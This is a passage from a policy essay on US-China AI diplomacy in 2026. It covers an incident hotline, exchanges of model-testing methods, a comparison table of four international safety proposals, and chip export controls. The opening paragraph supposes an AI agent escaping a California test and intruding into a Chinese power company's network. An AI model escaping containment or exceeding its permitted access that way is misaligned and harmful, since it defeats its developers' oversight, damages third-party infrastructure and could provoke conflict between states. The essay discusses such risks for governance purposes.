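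If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an attack from American servers and have to guess whether a government had ordered it. A prompt call through the channel could prevent retaliation, which would benefit both countries.

But the American official can only make the call if he knows about the escape, and no American statute clearly requires the developer to tell him quickly. He also has to admit that an American company lost control of its model, and the Chinese government could use that admission in its next argument about regulation or trade. Speaking first therefore puts a country at a disadvantage, as in the precaution table. A short agreed list of incidents that always require a call would reduce this disadvantage, because officials would be following the list, not volunteering an embarrassment.

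The talks may also touch on the institutes' work. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release. He spoke ahead of Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen in November. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina also recommends technical exchanges on evaluation, and considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic".

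Much of the Network's guide would suit such an exchange, because it reveals nothing about American models and would make Chinese developers' published scores easier to trust. The two sides would find it harder to discuss how to bring out a model's full abilities in a hacking test, because the same knowledge helps an attacker.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report that ThePrint carried, that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. American officials usually describe Chinese models as the danger, so a dialogue in which each side has to answer for its own companies would be an improvement.

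### Four proposals of November 2026

While the two governments prepared for Shenzhen, several others made proposals. The first was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports.

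Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, followed on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Meanwhile, the United States joined eight partners in a narrower agreement on supply chains.

| Proposal | Participants | Commitments | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris Call** | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None, and no deadlines or common limits on risk |
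| **UN framework** | Addressed to all countries | Still to be negotiated | Guterres wants independent oversight |
| **Manchester Compact** | Intended for the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Not yet specified |
| **Nine-government accord** | The United States and eight partners | Identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China | No public penalties |

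Only the Paris Call has signatures from the companies that would have to change their behaviour. This makes it more practical than a text that binds only diplomats, and OpenAI or Anthropic would do some damage to their reputations by openly ignoring it. But the Call's phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a test isn't appropriate. Anthropic could have signed in August and still launched Mythos 5.1 in September without involving the British institute. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call also leaves out much of the industry.

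A UN framework could include every country, giving those outside the Network a say in it. The obstacle is American opposition, which already extends to much weaker UN projects. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI's risks and benefits. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, although the panel can only publish reports. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can both veto its decisions. A framework agreed within a year would therefore probably be a General Assembly resolution, which countries could use as a model for their own laws or ignore.

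The Manchester Compact would have a better chance of getting the United States and China to agree to the same document, since both belong to the G20 and neither would have to accept a new organisation. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block any sentence it disliked. The proposal's most useful item is independent checks, because the British institute already knows how to do them.

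But Britain cannot yet require such checks at home. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Basel Committee's members also agreed on rules before writing them into law, but they could already give orders to their banks. If the Compact leads to no bill, Britain will have promised checks that its own institute can carry out only with a company's consent.

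The nine-government accord described in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times report, deliberately excludes China. Its members do not need Chinese consent to protect their own factories and technology, and they might also close gaps that one country cannot close alone. Just Security reports that Kratsios has said Moonshot got access to advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand. American export controls therefore work only as well as those of the countries where the chips end up.

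An accord of this kind could slow Chinese developers and lengthen the lag that gives defenders time, but it would not make Chinese models safer. The United States is pursuing it while also asking China to exchange testing methods, much as it restricted chips and negotiated the incident channel in the same year. China may accept the incident channel despite such restrictions, because the channel protects it whatever happens to the chip trade. China has much less reason to accept testing before release, because a Chinese developer would be handing an unreleased model to governments that are trying to hold it back.
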